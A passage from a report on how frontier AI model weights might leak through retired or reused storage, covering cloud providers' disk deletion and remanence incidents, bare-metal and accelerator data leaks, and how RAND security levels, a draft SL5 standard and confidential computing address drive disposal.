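| Deletion from backups | Within 180 days of the request | No figure in the 2024 report | Within the same 180 days |
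| Retired drives | Overwritten and checked, otherwise crushed or shredded | Decommissioned with NIST techniques before leaving AWS's control | Purged or destroyed |

These figures are not equally binding. Google commits to the 180 days, but the 24 hours is a goal and the two months is typical. Microsoft's two 90-day periods are contractual, although the second applies only to services its terms list as in scope. Neither company promises that a particular piece of data will be physically gone from a particular drive by a certain date.

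AWS publishes fewer deadlines, but its report is part of an outside audit. In it, AWS's managers state that its controls gave "reasonable assurance" of meeting its commitments from October 2023 to September 2024, and an auditor gives an opinion on that statement. AWS's *SOC FAQs* explains that the public gets this short version, while customers can obtain the fuller SOC 2 report. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announced a newer set that covers 188 services up to March 2026. Google and Microsoft commission similar audits. These auditors check whether a company followed its own procedures and do not normally take drives apart to look for data.

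### What the providers do with old drives

Google tracks each piece of storage equipment by barcode and uses measures such as metal detectors to stop people from carrying it out. When Google retires a hard disk, authorized staff overwrite it with zeros and verify the result in several steps. If they can't erase it, they lock it up until someone can crush or shred it. NIST now advises against shredding for more sensitive data, so protecting that data depends heavily on Google's encryption of stored data.

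Microsoft purges or destroys its drives, following the 2014 edition of the NIST guidelines. Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* says the company classifies the data as moderately sensitive for disposal. A developer that rates its weights as highly sensitive may therefore get a weaker disposal rule on Azure than it would choose for its own drives. It can't easily ask for an exception, because other customers' data is on the same drives.

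Microsoft has given differing accounts of how it handles failed drives. In a Q&A, Microsoft (2017) wrote that it physically destroyed disks and that auditors reviewed the records. According to its current description of data management, a failed drive can go back to the manufacturer for repair or replacement once staff have securely erased or destroyed it. The policy may have changed, or the earlier answer may have been a simplification. Either way, a drive that stored a cloud customer's data can be returned under warranty without the customer knowing the drive existed.

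For transport, the company requires sealed containers, an inventory at both ends and two employees to supervise any storage media that leave the secured area. Microsoft's *Datacenter asset management* says authorized staff accompany the media until their destruction. SAP lost its flash drives between two buildings on one site, so it is sensible for the rules to cover transport as well as shredding.

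### How a released virtual disk can expose data

Most cloud customers rent a virtual disk rather than a physical drive. A virtual disk is a share of the provider's storage that works like an ordinary drive on the customer's machine. When a customer gives up a virtual disk, the provider marks the underlying blocks as free, as a computer does with a deleted file, and may later use them in another customer's disk. If the first customer stored model weights in those blocks and the provider passes read requests straight to the hardware, the second customer can read the weights with normal software.

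Cloud providers can keep one customer's data from reaching the next by filling the storage space with zeros before reassigning it, but overwriting takes time and slows the system for everyone. In *Data protection in Amazon EC2*, AWS guarantees that volumes from its main virtual disk service contain either zeros or random-looking data before a customer uses them.

Azure uses a method that takes less work, which Microsoft (2014) explained. A new virtual disk has no physical space, only an empty table for matching its addresses to physical blocks. When the customer first writes to an address, the software assigns a physical block and records it in the table. If the customer reads an address they have never written to, the software finds no entry and returns zeros without reading the physical disk, which engineers call zero-on-read. The customer can't request a free physical block, because their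 virtual machine can only use addresses on its own virtual disk.

Zero-on-read hides old data without removing it. In 2014, Microsoft said that its storage service rarely took more than two days to overwrite deleted data. But it compared the process to a half-life, in which the chance that data survives keeps halving and never reaches zero. If the half-life were two days, about 0.1 percent of a deleted model would remain after 20 days, or 0.8 GB out of 810 GB. Microsoft gave no upper limit on the time to overwrite data on virtual machines' local disks. In later guidance, it omits the two-day figure and says only that the time varies.

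Azure customers can't erase old data sooner by overwriting their files. The storage system writes all new data in sequence, so the old version stays where it was until the system reclaims the space, much as on a flash drive. AWS says that when a customer overwrites a virtual disk, the writes reach the underlying media. If those media are flash drives, their firmware may still put the new data somewhere else.

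A third defense is to encrypt each volume with its own key and destroy the key when the customer leaves. The next customer's volume has a different key, so if a fault exposed the old blocks, that customer would see only noise. Encryption also protects the data from the provider's staff and from anyone who later obtains the drive, whereas zero-on-read works only when reads go through the provider's software.

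Azure customers can hold the wrapping key themselves and delete it. Older AWS advice, reproduced in Tenable's *Decommission Data and Media Securely*, suggested keeping such keys outside the cloud. Once the customer deletes the key, the provider can delete the encrypted data at its own pace, as long as no readable copy of the data or key exists elsewhere.

### Leftover data at Rackspace, VPS.NET and DigitalOcean

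Some providers have left out these defenses. The British firm Context Information Security rented machines from Amazon, Gigenet, Rackspace and VPS.NET and looked for other people's data on the disks. *Assessing Cloud Node Security* (2011) reported that the firm had found usernames, passwords, client data and database contents, but didn't say which providers' disks held them. Context named the providers in April 2012. According to Silicon UK, the leftover data had been at Rackspace and VPS.NET, while Amazon and Gigenet passed this test.

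Context's Mike Jordon pointed out that an attacker could automate the search by renting a machine, copying whatever was on its disk, giving the machine up and renting another. Unlike someone buying old drives at auction, the attacker can work remotely and won't run out of disks. But the attacker can't choose the victim, and would need luck to get a disk with anything as large as a model on it.

Rackspace had long been zeroing its disks, but the process didn't work in every configuration. It moved its Linux customers to different virtualization software and cleaned up the remaining data fragments, and Context confirmed the fix. Rackspace said it knew of no case of anyone misusing the flaw. This is only mildly reassuring, because reading one's own rented disk looks like normal use.

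VPS.NET fixed the problem with a patch from OnApp, whose cloud software more than 250 other providers also used. OnApp made erasing the leftover data optional. Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws* reports that Carlos Rego, an OnApp executive, said that overwriting data with zeros strains the systems and that some cheap providers might be unable to afford it. He also doubted that the leftover data was of much use. A sample of four providers, two of them affected, is far too small to estimate a rate for the industry, but OnApp's position suggests that other providers had the same flaw and that some chose to leave it unfixed.

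At one point in 2013, the American provider DigitalOcean erased every virtual disk when a customer gave up a server. As its business grew, the erasing slowed its systems, so it made erasure optional and turned it off by default. It didn't announce the change by email to customers who managed their servers through its programming interface. That December, the researcher Jeffrey Paul reported recovering another customer's web server logs from the day before, according to VentureBeat's *IaaS provider DigitalOcean finds itself back in security trouble*. eWeek reported that the problem affected only customers who used the programming interface.

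DigitalOcean at first denied that any data had "leaked" between accounts, arguing that customers could have asked for erasure. Two days later, in an update to *Transparency regarding data security*, it wrote "We Messed Up!" The company had two kinds of virtual disk. One already returned zeros for any block the customer had not written to (zero-on-read), and the other gave direct access to whatever data was stored there. DigitalOcean made erasure the default again for every deleted server and added zero-on-read to the second kind of disk, so that a new customer would see zeros even if the erasure had failed.

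Both cases happened because overwriting disks takes time and resources. Giving each disk its own encryption key largely avoids this, since the provider can delete the key instead. A developer should still ask a small provider which method it uses.

### A later search for remnants

*Detection of Cross-Instance Cloud Data Remanence via Sector-Level Differential Analysis* (2019), a study at George Mason University, searched for leftover data more systematically than earlier investigators, who had looked for things that obviously belonged to someone else, such as names or passwords. It started several virtual machines from each of a provider's templates, collected the supposedly empty space on their disks, and compared that space with the files in the provider's other templates. A match meant that data from a machine built from one template had turned up on a machine built from another.

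The method found matches in a university's cloud and at AWS, but the matched data came from the providers' templates, which are not secret. Other fragments matched nothing and could have come from untested templates, the provider's own operations or earlier customers.

The AWS result appears to conflict with the company's guarantee that new volumes are empty. Machines started from the same template had different data in their empty space. That is evidence against a harmless explanation, in which AWS prepared some templates on disks that had held other templates and copied the leftover data along with them, because machines started from the same template should then have had the same leftover data. The study did not establish that any customer's data had reached another customer, and a finding from 2019 is weak evidence about AWS's disks in 2026.

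### Images, snapshots and old versions

Customers also expose deleted data by sharing copies of a disk. A machine image is a saved disk that other people can use to start a virtual machine. If the imaging software copies the disk block by block, it also copies the free space, including any deleted files still there.

In *A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service*, Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues (2012) examined 1,100 randomly chosen public Linux images and recovered deleted files from 98 percent of them, about 28 GB in all. That is about 26 MB per image, which is tiny compared with a model's weights but enough to hold passwords and access keys. The results cover only images that people chose to publish, and many of the recovered files were probably harmless leftovers from installing software. An engineer who tests a private model on a machine, deletes the weights and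 then publishes the machine as an image could leave the weights recoverable in the same way.

Snapshots of virtual disks carry a similar risk, because one setting can make a private snapshot public. The owner may not have deleted anything from the disk, in which case anyone who opens the snapshot gets the complete files. In 2019, Ben Morris of the security firm Bishop Fox found passwords, keys and source code in public AWS snapshots, and estimated about 1,250 such exposures across AWS's regions. AWS has since added a setting that blocks public sharing for a whole account.

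Old versions of objects are even less visible. In Amazon's object storage, customers can turn on versioning, which keeps an object's previous contents when someone replaces or deletes it. Deleting the object then only adds a marker that hides it, and the old version stays until a person or an expiry rule removes it. Azure has a similar option, and also keeps a deleted storage account for two weeks. Microsoft advises customers who want to avoid that delay to delete the individual objects first.

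A developer that replaces an 810 GB file ten times with versioning on has 8.1 TB of old weights in its account. The monthly bill is a fairly good way to notice them, since the provider charges for old versions too. Anyone who gets into the account can reach these copies, though keeping them is not itself a leak. The provider's deletion deadlines don't start until someone deletes the old versions.

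### Rented physical machines

AI developers often rent whole servers, known as bare metal, because training needs all of a machine's accelerators and as much speed as possible. On many of these servers, the customer's operating system addresses the drives directly, without virtualization software in between, so the provider can't rely on zero-on-read and has to clean the machine before another customer uses it.

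The local drives hold the most data. A server with eight 3.84 TB drives can hold five full checkpoints of a model the size of the largest Llama 3. AWS encrypts its local flash drives with a separate key for each customer and volume. A hardware module in the server generates the keys and destroys them when the customer stops or terminates the machine. AWS's staff can't access the keys. Customers can't turn the encryption off, so it protects the data even if the developer forgets to delete anything. A developer who stops a machine before copying its last checkpoint elsewhere therefore loses that checkpoint.

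AWS also rents out racks, called Outposts, that stand in the customer's own building. Removing a rack's security key makes its stored data unreadable, so the customer can erase the rack before AWS collects it. This gives the customer more control than most leases do.

Providers without such hardware rely on cleaning software. Ironic, the open-source program that many cloud providers use to manage bare-metal servers, can erase whole drives between customers or remove only the metadata that describes how the drive is organized. The second option is much quicker but leaves the contents in place, as deleting a file does. A provider that advertises automatic cleaning may be using either option.

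Cleaning a server's drives may leave altered firmware in place. *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (Eclypsium, 2019) describes a test on a server rented from IBM. Eclypsium, a security company, made a harmless change to the firmware of the server's management controller and created an extra user account on the controller. It then gave up the server and rented the same one again. IBM's cleaning had removed the account, but the altered firmware was still there.

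The departing customer's weights are unlikely to be on the controller, but a malicious customer could leave firmware there that gives it access to the next customer's running server and everything on it. IBM rated the problem low in severity but responded by reinstalling the controller firmware, erasing its logs and changing its passwords between customers. Eclypsium tested one provider's service and did not show that anyone had used the weakness against a real customer.

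### Accelerators that several users share

Data can also pass between users inside an accelerator while the power is on. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read what another had left in the small, fast memory that the processing units use during a calculation. They did not find the flaw on the GPUs they tested from Intel, Arm and NVIDIA, whose hardware is used for much of AI training.

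On one AMD graphics card, a language model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 MB for each question a user asked. The researchers reconstructed the model's answer from this data, but they did not recover its weights, which would take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so a developer that rents whole machines is much less exposed than one that shares them.

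Apple had fixed its newest chips by the time of publication, but at least one older laptop remained vulnerable. Qualcomm and Imagination released patches for some products, and AMD announced an optional mode that would stop programs from sharing the GPU in this way. Clearing the memory between programs solves the problem but slows processing somewhat.

Some clouds rent out FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange, to speed up particular calculations. Clearing these chips can leave traces of an earlier user's data. A transistor that holds the same value for many hours ages slightly, which changes how fast signals travel through that part of the chip. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Weng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a later user of an FPGA at AWS could measure this change and infer some of the values an earlier user had held there.

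The later user has to get the same chip and know how the earlier user laid out the circuit. The technique recovers individual bits that stayed in place for a long time, so it threatens an encryption key much more than terabytes of weights that stream through the chip. No erase command can undo the aging, but it partly fades with time, so a provider could leave a chip idle before renting it out again. Customers can also avoid holding a secret value in one place for hours.

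## What AI developers have published, and which practices close the path

A cloud provider erases the drives it owns, but a developer still decides how many copies of its model exist, who holds the encryption keys and what its own staff do with old hardware. The most detailed public advice on these decisions comes from researchers outside the AI companies, who consulted the companies' security staff. The researchers discuss the theft of weights at length but say little about discarded drives.

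### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each of its security levels by the attacker that it should stop. For each level it lists measures that its experts considered a rough minimum, and each level includes everything required by the levels below it. These are the attackers, with the measures that matter most for retired hardware:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that affect retired hardware |
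|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | A best effort to encrypt weights, with keys of at least 128 bits |
| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | 256-bit encryption, keys in a management system, weights only on servers, a check for stray copies |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | A few central storage locations, approval for each full copy, the rules in SP 800-171 |
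| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year and up to $10 million, backed by a state | Keys that stay inside trusted hardware, the controls in FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | An isolated network, approval by several people before any drive leaves, no way to recover a lost key |

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in information security. The resulting lists of security measures include shredding work-related paper from SL2 upward. They include no separate measure for discarded drives at any level, although the same study describes unwiped devices in the trash as an easy opportunity for attackers.

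RAND's security benchmark covers drive sanitization through other standards. At SL3, RAND asks developers to adopt the measures in SP 800-171, which include sanitizing or destroying media before disposal or reuse. At SL4, it adds the FedRAMP High controls, which include the media sanitization control MP-6. FedRAMP is the US government's security program for cloud services, and developers don't have to be certified under it to meet the benchmark. A developer could therefore meet SL4 by its own assessment, without an outside auditor checking how it disposes of drives.

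This order doesn't fit the risk from second-hand drives very well. Someone with $1,000 and no hacking skill can buy several used drives at an auction, yet sanitization first appears at a level meant to stop ten professionals with $1 million. A developer that fully meets SL2 is still reasonably safe, because its drives should contain only encrypted weights and the keys should be stored elsewhere. A developer at SL1 is less protected, because it has only made a best effort to encrypt.

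### How the same lists protect old drives

Several measures that RAND chose mainly to stop hackers and insiders also limit what someone could recover from a retired drive. At SL3, each full copy of a model, for example to set up a new data center, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people can make copies. If the developer keeps records of the approvals, it can later look up which machines received a model, though it also has to record which drives were in them.

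RAND also recommends keeping weights and their keys on dedicated machines that the developer doesn't share with other organizations or less secure applications. A short list of sensitive machines makes it easier to decide which drives need the strictest disposal. Dedicated machines also reduce the risk that a cloud provider gives freed space on the same drive to another customer, at least until the developer gives up the machine.

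At SL3, a developer must confirm that any supplier that might have access to sensitive material is about as secure as the developer itself. This includes a disposal contractor that collects readable drives. The moving company that Morgan Stanley hired, which had no experience destroying data, would have failed this test. At SL4, no third party may have access to the weights or to the protected area where they are stored. Taken literally, this rules out returning a readable drive under warranty, and perhaps also letting the vendor's engineer in to replace it.

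RAND's reasoning about network limits also helps show how much of a model a thief would need. Models still work decently at 4 bits per weight, so a usable copy of the largest Llama 3 could take up about 203 GB instead of 810 GB. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the model process each token. RAND suggests that even 25 percent of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities. If a model of this kind had 405 billion weights, a quarter of them at 4 bits each would take up about 51 GB.

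RAND doubts that 1 percent of the weights would be meaningfully useful, but warns that this could change. If RAND is right, one drive from a pool of 1,000, holding 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the model, is a minor concern. A boot drive of a few hundred gigabytes could be a serious concern, because it has room for a complete 4-bit copy and a technician might think it too small to hold a model.

### Drives that leave an isolated network

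At SL5, RAND lets developers store weights either on a network with no connection to the outside world or in a sealed device that can run the model but can't output its weights.

For the isolated network, RAND calls for several people to approve anything that leaves, including hard drives. The information has to be encrypted and carried on media that are easy to destroy and too small to hold a hundredth of the weights, such as the optical discs RAND suggests. For an 810 GB model, the limit would be 8.1 GB, less than two ordinary DVDs hold. No more than 50 GB in total may leave per month.

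RAND seems to have had deliberate transfers in mind, since it doesn't discuss broken drives. But a single dead 15 TB drive exceeds the size limit, whatever it contains. A developer that followed the rule strictly would have to destroy its old drives inside the isolated area. It would need its own furnace, or a machine that grinds drives into very fine particles, and would have to plan for this when designing the building.

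The sealed device is based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that companies use to guard their most important encryption keys. This box would also hold the weights. Nobody could remove a drive and sell it separately, but a retired box would contain a whole model until someone erased it. If the box went missing before then, only the enclosure would protect the weights. RAND calls for an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels, so it's unclear how strong the enclosure should be. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

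### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1. It is designed for attacks on the scale of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft adds guidance to selected controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose controls from ten families, but none from media protection, the family that includes MP-6. They also left out SR-12, NIST's control for disposing of components. The draft mentions disposal once, in NIST's own explanation of a control on tamper protection, which lists it as a stage of a system's life. The guidance Thiergart and colleagues add to that control covers only design, manufacturing and integration.

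Thiergart and colleagues probably consider disposal important, even though their first draft omits it. The draft covers requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, whereas a company can set up a decent disposal program in months. They state that most controls from existing high-security baselines are necessary as well. They plan to show how their requirements relate to Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High and therefore its rules on media. Until they do, a developer that relies on the draft alone will find no instructions for retired drives.

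The draft would also give developers more media to retire. It would keep machines with direct access to the weights in what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, each in a single building. Enclaves at different sites would have no direct network connection, and hardware would limit how fast data can leave each one, so any larger transfer would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

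Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, training one model at several sites that exchange their latest adjustments every day on such media. If two sites each send the other 810 GB a day, they make 730 shipments a year. If each shipment changes hands three times and one handover in a thousand loses it, about two a year will go missing.

Encryption should make those losses harmless, provided the key doesn't travel with the data. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" during transfers but doesn't specify them or cover what happens to the media after delivery. A sensible rule would be to use a new key for each shipment and destroy every copy of it once the receiving site has checked the data. Thiergart and colleagues admit that physical transfers might make training across several sites impractical, and they are still asking experts whether encrypted network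 links could be safe enough, which would make most of these shipments unnecessary.

Two other requirements in the draft would help with retired drives. Sensitive operations on the weights or their keys need two authorized people, at least one of them from the company's most thoroughly vetted group. Each company decides which operations count, and destroying a drive is an obvious candidate. The company must also continuously escort vendors and other visitors in secure areas and log what they do there, so an engineer replacing a part could not easily leave with the old one unnoticed.

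### RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes the explicit rules for old hardware that were missing from the 2024 lists. It considers how to protect the methods and design knowledge behind AI models. The study defines five further security levels, for these insights rather than for weights, and a developer is supposed to meet a suitable weight level first.

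At the second insight level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask developers to sanitize or destroy devices and paper that might contain sensitive methods. At the third, they ask developers to sanitize decommissioned storage according to the 2025 NIST guidelines or an equivalent process. These rules apply to drives that hold insights, but they point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a developer should apply the same rules to drives that hold weights.

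A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. In one of the study's examples, a company aims for the fourth level for weights but only the second for insights. That company would still have to sanitize or destroy old devices, and FedRAMP High would also require it to sanitize media.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cryptographic erase, overwriting in several passes, and destruction as examples of acceptable methods at the third level. Overwriting is unreliable on flash drives, so a developer should follow the NIST guidelines directly and not treat the three examples as interchangeable.

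Some of their other measures would close smaller gaps:

- Administrators can destroy the keys of a lost or stolen device remotely.
- Servers encrypt any working memory that they move to disk, and they don't hibernate, which would save the whole memory there.
- Temporary copies expire after a set time or at the end of a project, without anyone having to remember to delete them.
- Each group of secrets has its own encryption keys, including for backups, so one leaked key exposes only some of the tapes.
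- Two people handle any media that carry data between isolated areas, and they check the contents before and after the move.

At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers replace critical hardware at short, fixed intervals, before it accumulates vulnerabilities. Newer hardware may well be safer while it's running, but replacing it more often would leave developers with more drives to dispose of. A developer with 10,000 drives that replaced them every three years instead of every five would retire about 3,300 a year instead of 2,000, and would need a larger disposal program.

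They also recommend keeping important security records on media that nobody can overwrite. A developer retiring such media has to destroy either the media themselves or the encryption key to their contents. The records shouldn't contain weights, but they might show an attacker where the weights are and who has access to them.

The study lists theft of storage devices by insiders, such as employees, separately from theft by intruders. Its example of insider theft is a shipyard contractor who stole almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment from the US Navy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention that training checkpoints are copies that may contain sensitive methods, and that a developer may guard them less carefully than the originals.

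### What the companies disclose

There is much less public evidence of what AI companies do with old drives. In 2024, RAND observed that the companies' frameworks for managing dangerous AI capabilities, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, had not yet set out concrete security measures. The companies have had more than two years to add detail, so this observation doesn't describe their current policies.

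Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services and also develop AI models, have published the clearest rules for handling retired drives. They published these rules to reassure cloud customers, and may treat drives that hold their own model weights the same way or more strictly.

The outside audits of these two companies and of Amazon's cloud division provide somewhat better evidence. They give a developer that rents from one of these providers some assurance about how it handles its drives, but they don't cover drives the developer owns or copies its researchers make elsewhere.

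Neither the RAND studies nor the SL5 draft reports how Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or xAI retire their own hardware. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, for their contributions. This shows that people in the industry take theft seriously, but the contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft, as it makes clear, and it gives no evidence of what technicians at their companies do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at their lower levels, which include the general rule on disposal.

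Developers have good reasons to keep some security details private, but they could disclose what share of their retired drives they accounted for last year, or whether an outsider checks their disposal process, without helping a thief much. Either disclosure would be more informative than a general statement that the company disposes of hardware securely.

### Decrypting weights only inside attested hardware

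A drive can contain readable weights only if some machine wrote them there unencrypted. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by decrypting data only inside a protected part of a processor or accelerator. In a typical design, it works as follows:

1. The developer stores only encrypted weights on its drives.
2. When the accelerator starts, it measures the software that it's about to run and signs the result with a key built into the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
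3. A key-management service checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only that accelerator can read.
5. The accelerator decrypts the weights in its own protected memory and runs the model. It encrypts any checkpoint before the rest of the server can access it.

If the system works as intended, everything on a retired data drive is encrypted, including any old checkpoints and leftover flash pages. The server's operating system can't read the protected memory, so it can't accidentally save weights to disk after a crash. Nobody has to identify a drive as sensitive before it leaves, so even forgotten drives are protected.

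RAND's version at SL4 is stricter, because the protected hardware generates the key and no copy exists elsewhere. The hardware may run only approved code, which returns the model's answers but never the weights or the key. The developer erases the weights on the drives by destroying the key inside the hardware.

Under RAND's design, an accelerator that holds no weights once the power is off might still store the key to the drives in the same server, which changes how a developer should retire it. If a developer returned the whole server without clearing that key, the next owner would have both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. The hardware should still prevent the new owner from extracting the weights, but they might be able to run the model. Nobody could confirm that the key was gone from a broken accelerator, so it would be as awkward to retire as a broken drive, and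 a contract that lets the developer keep broken accelerators would make more sense.

The available hardware doesn't yet meet these designs. In 2024, experts told RAND almost unanimously that confidential computing was the right next step, but the technology for GPUs was new and did not protect against physical attacks. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depended on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial designs still left physical attacks out of their security goals. Someone who controlled the server might also combine several approved operations to smuggle data out.

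These weaknesses matter mainly for running machines and for complete servers that leave with a key inside, and much less for a single data drive, which holds only ciphertext and not the key. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit for its retired drives now by encrypting weights with keys from a separate service, even if its accelerators aren't ready for the full design. The full design will take longer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chipmakers need years to add such features and that customers have to ask for them before the chip's design is final.

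### How the practices work together

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Testers examine each layer separately and fail the whole system if any layer fails.

Technicians usually erase and shred drives from the same list, so a drive missing from that list skips both steps. If a developer retires 2,000 drives a year and 1 percent are missing from the list, 20 drives a year are neither erased nor shredded. Encryption with keys stored elsewhere doesn't depend on the list, because the server encrypts data as it writes it. If encryption covers 99 percent of all drives, and its gaps are unrelated to the gaps in the list, about one unlisted and unencrypted drive will leave the developer every five years.

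The gaps are probably related, though, because a researcher who sets up an unofficial server may skip both the register and the standard encryption. In the worst case, all 20 missing drives could be readable. A developer therefore needs to search for stray copies of the weights even if its official systems encrypt everything.

Developers can also reduce the number of copies they keep. If a developer saved a 5.7 TB checkpoint every five minutes for 54 days and kept them all, it would have about 88 petabytes. If it kept only one per day, it would have about 0.3 petabytes. Each checkpoint should have its own encryption key, and automatic expiry should destroy that key as well as delete the file. The developer also has to exempt the few checkpoints it wants to keep and record where they are.

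Independent sampling tests whether the other practices are working. Someone who didn't do the original work has to recheck a random selection of the drives before they leave. If 20 of the year's 2,000 drives are still readable, a sample of 100 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 96 percent chance. Sampling can't find a drive that was never put with the others for disposal.

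The table lists the main practices, with the evidence for each and the gaps that remain.

| Practice | Exits it closes | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys outside the drive and server | Warranty returns, resale, theft, lost backup tapes | Strong: the cipher is sound, and the method works on dead or missing drives | Copied keys, data written before encryption, old servers that can still request keys |
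| Register of copies and drives | Forgotten drives, swapped drives, losses between sites | Good: serial numbers revealed Apple's losses, and poor records delayed Morgan Stanley's discovery | Copies nobody recorded; a register reveals a loss but doesn't prevent it |
| Checkpoint expiry | Old copies on reused, returned or resold drives | Limited: Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend expiring copies, but no test measures the effect | Deleted data whose key survives, checkpoints that the developer keeps |
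| Erasing before transport | Theft on the road, dishonest contractors, careless resale | Good: in Japan and at Morgan Stanley, readable drives reached buyers after a contractor took them | Dead drives, erase commands that fail without an error |
| On-site destruction | Transport, contractors, resale | Good if the method suits the medium | Theft before destruction, as at SAP; large fragments from coarse shredders |
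| Drive-retention contracts | Warranty returns, and lease returns if the lessor agrees | Moderate: the terms are clear, but no study compares results | Drives returned by habit, recalled parts, drives that the customer still has to destroy |
| Two-person control | Theft by one employee, false records of destruction | Moderate: NIST and RAND support it, and one employee was enough to steal the drives in Japan | Employees who work together, as Apple alleged at its recycler; a second person who signs without looking |
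| Independent sampling | Skipped steps, erase commands that don't work | Good for common failures: the 2011 tests found a drive that reported success but had erased nothing | Rare failures, hidden areas of flash drives, drives missing from the sample |
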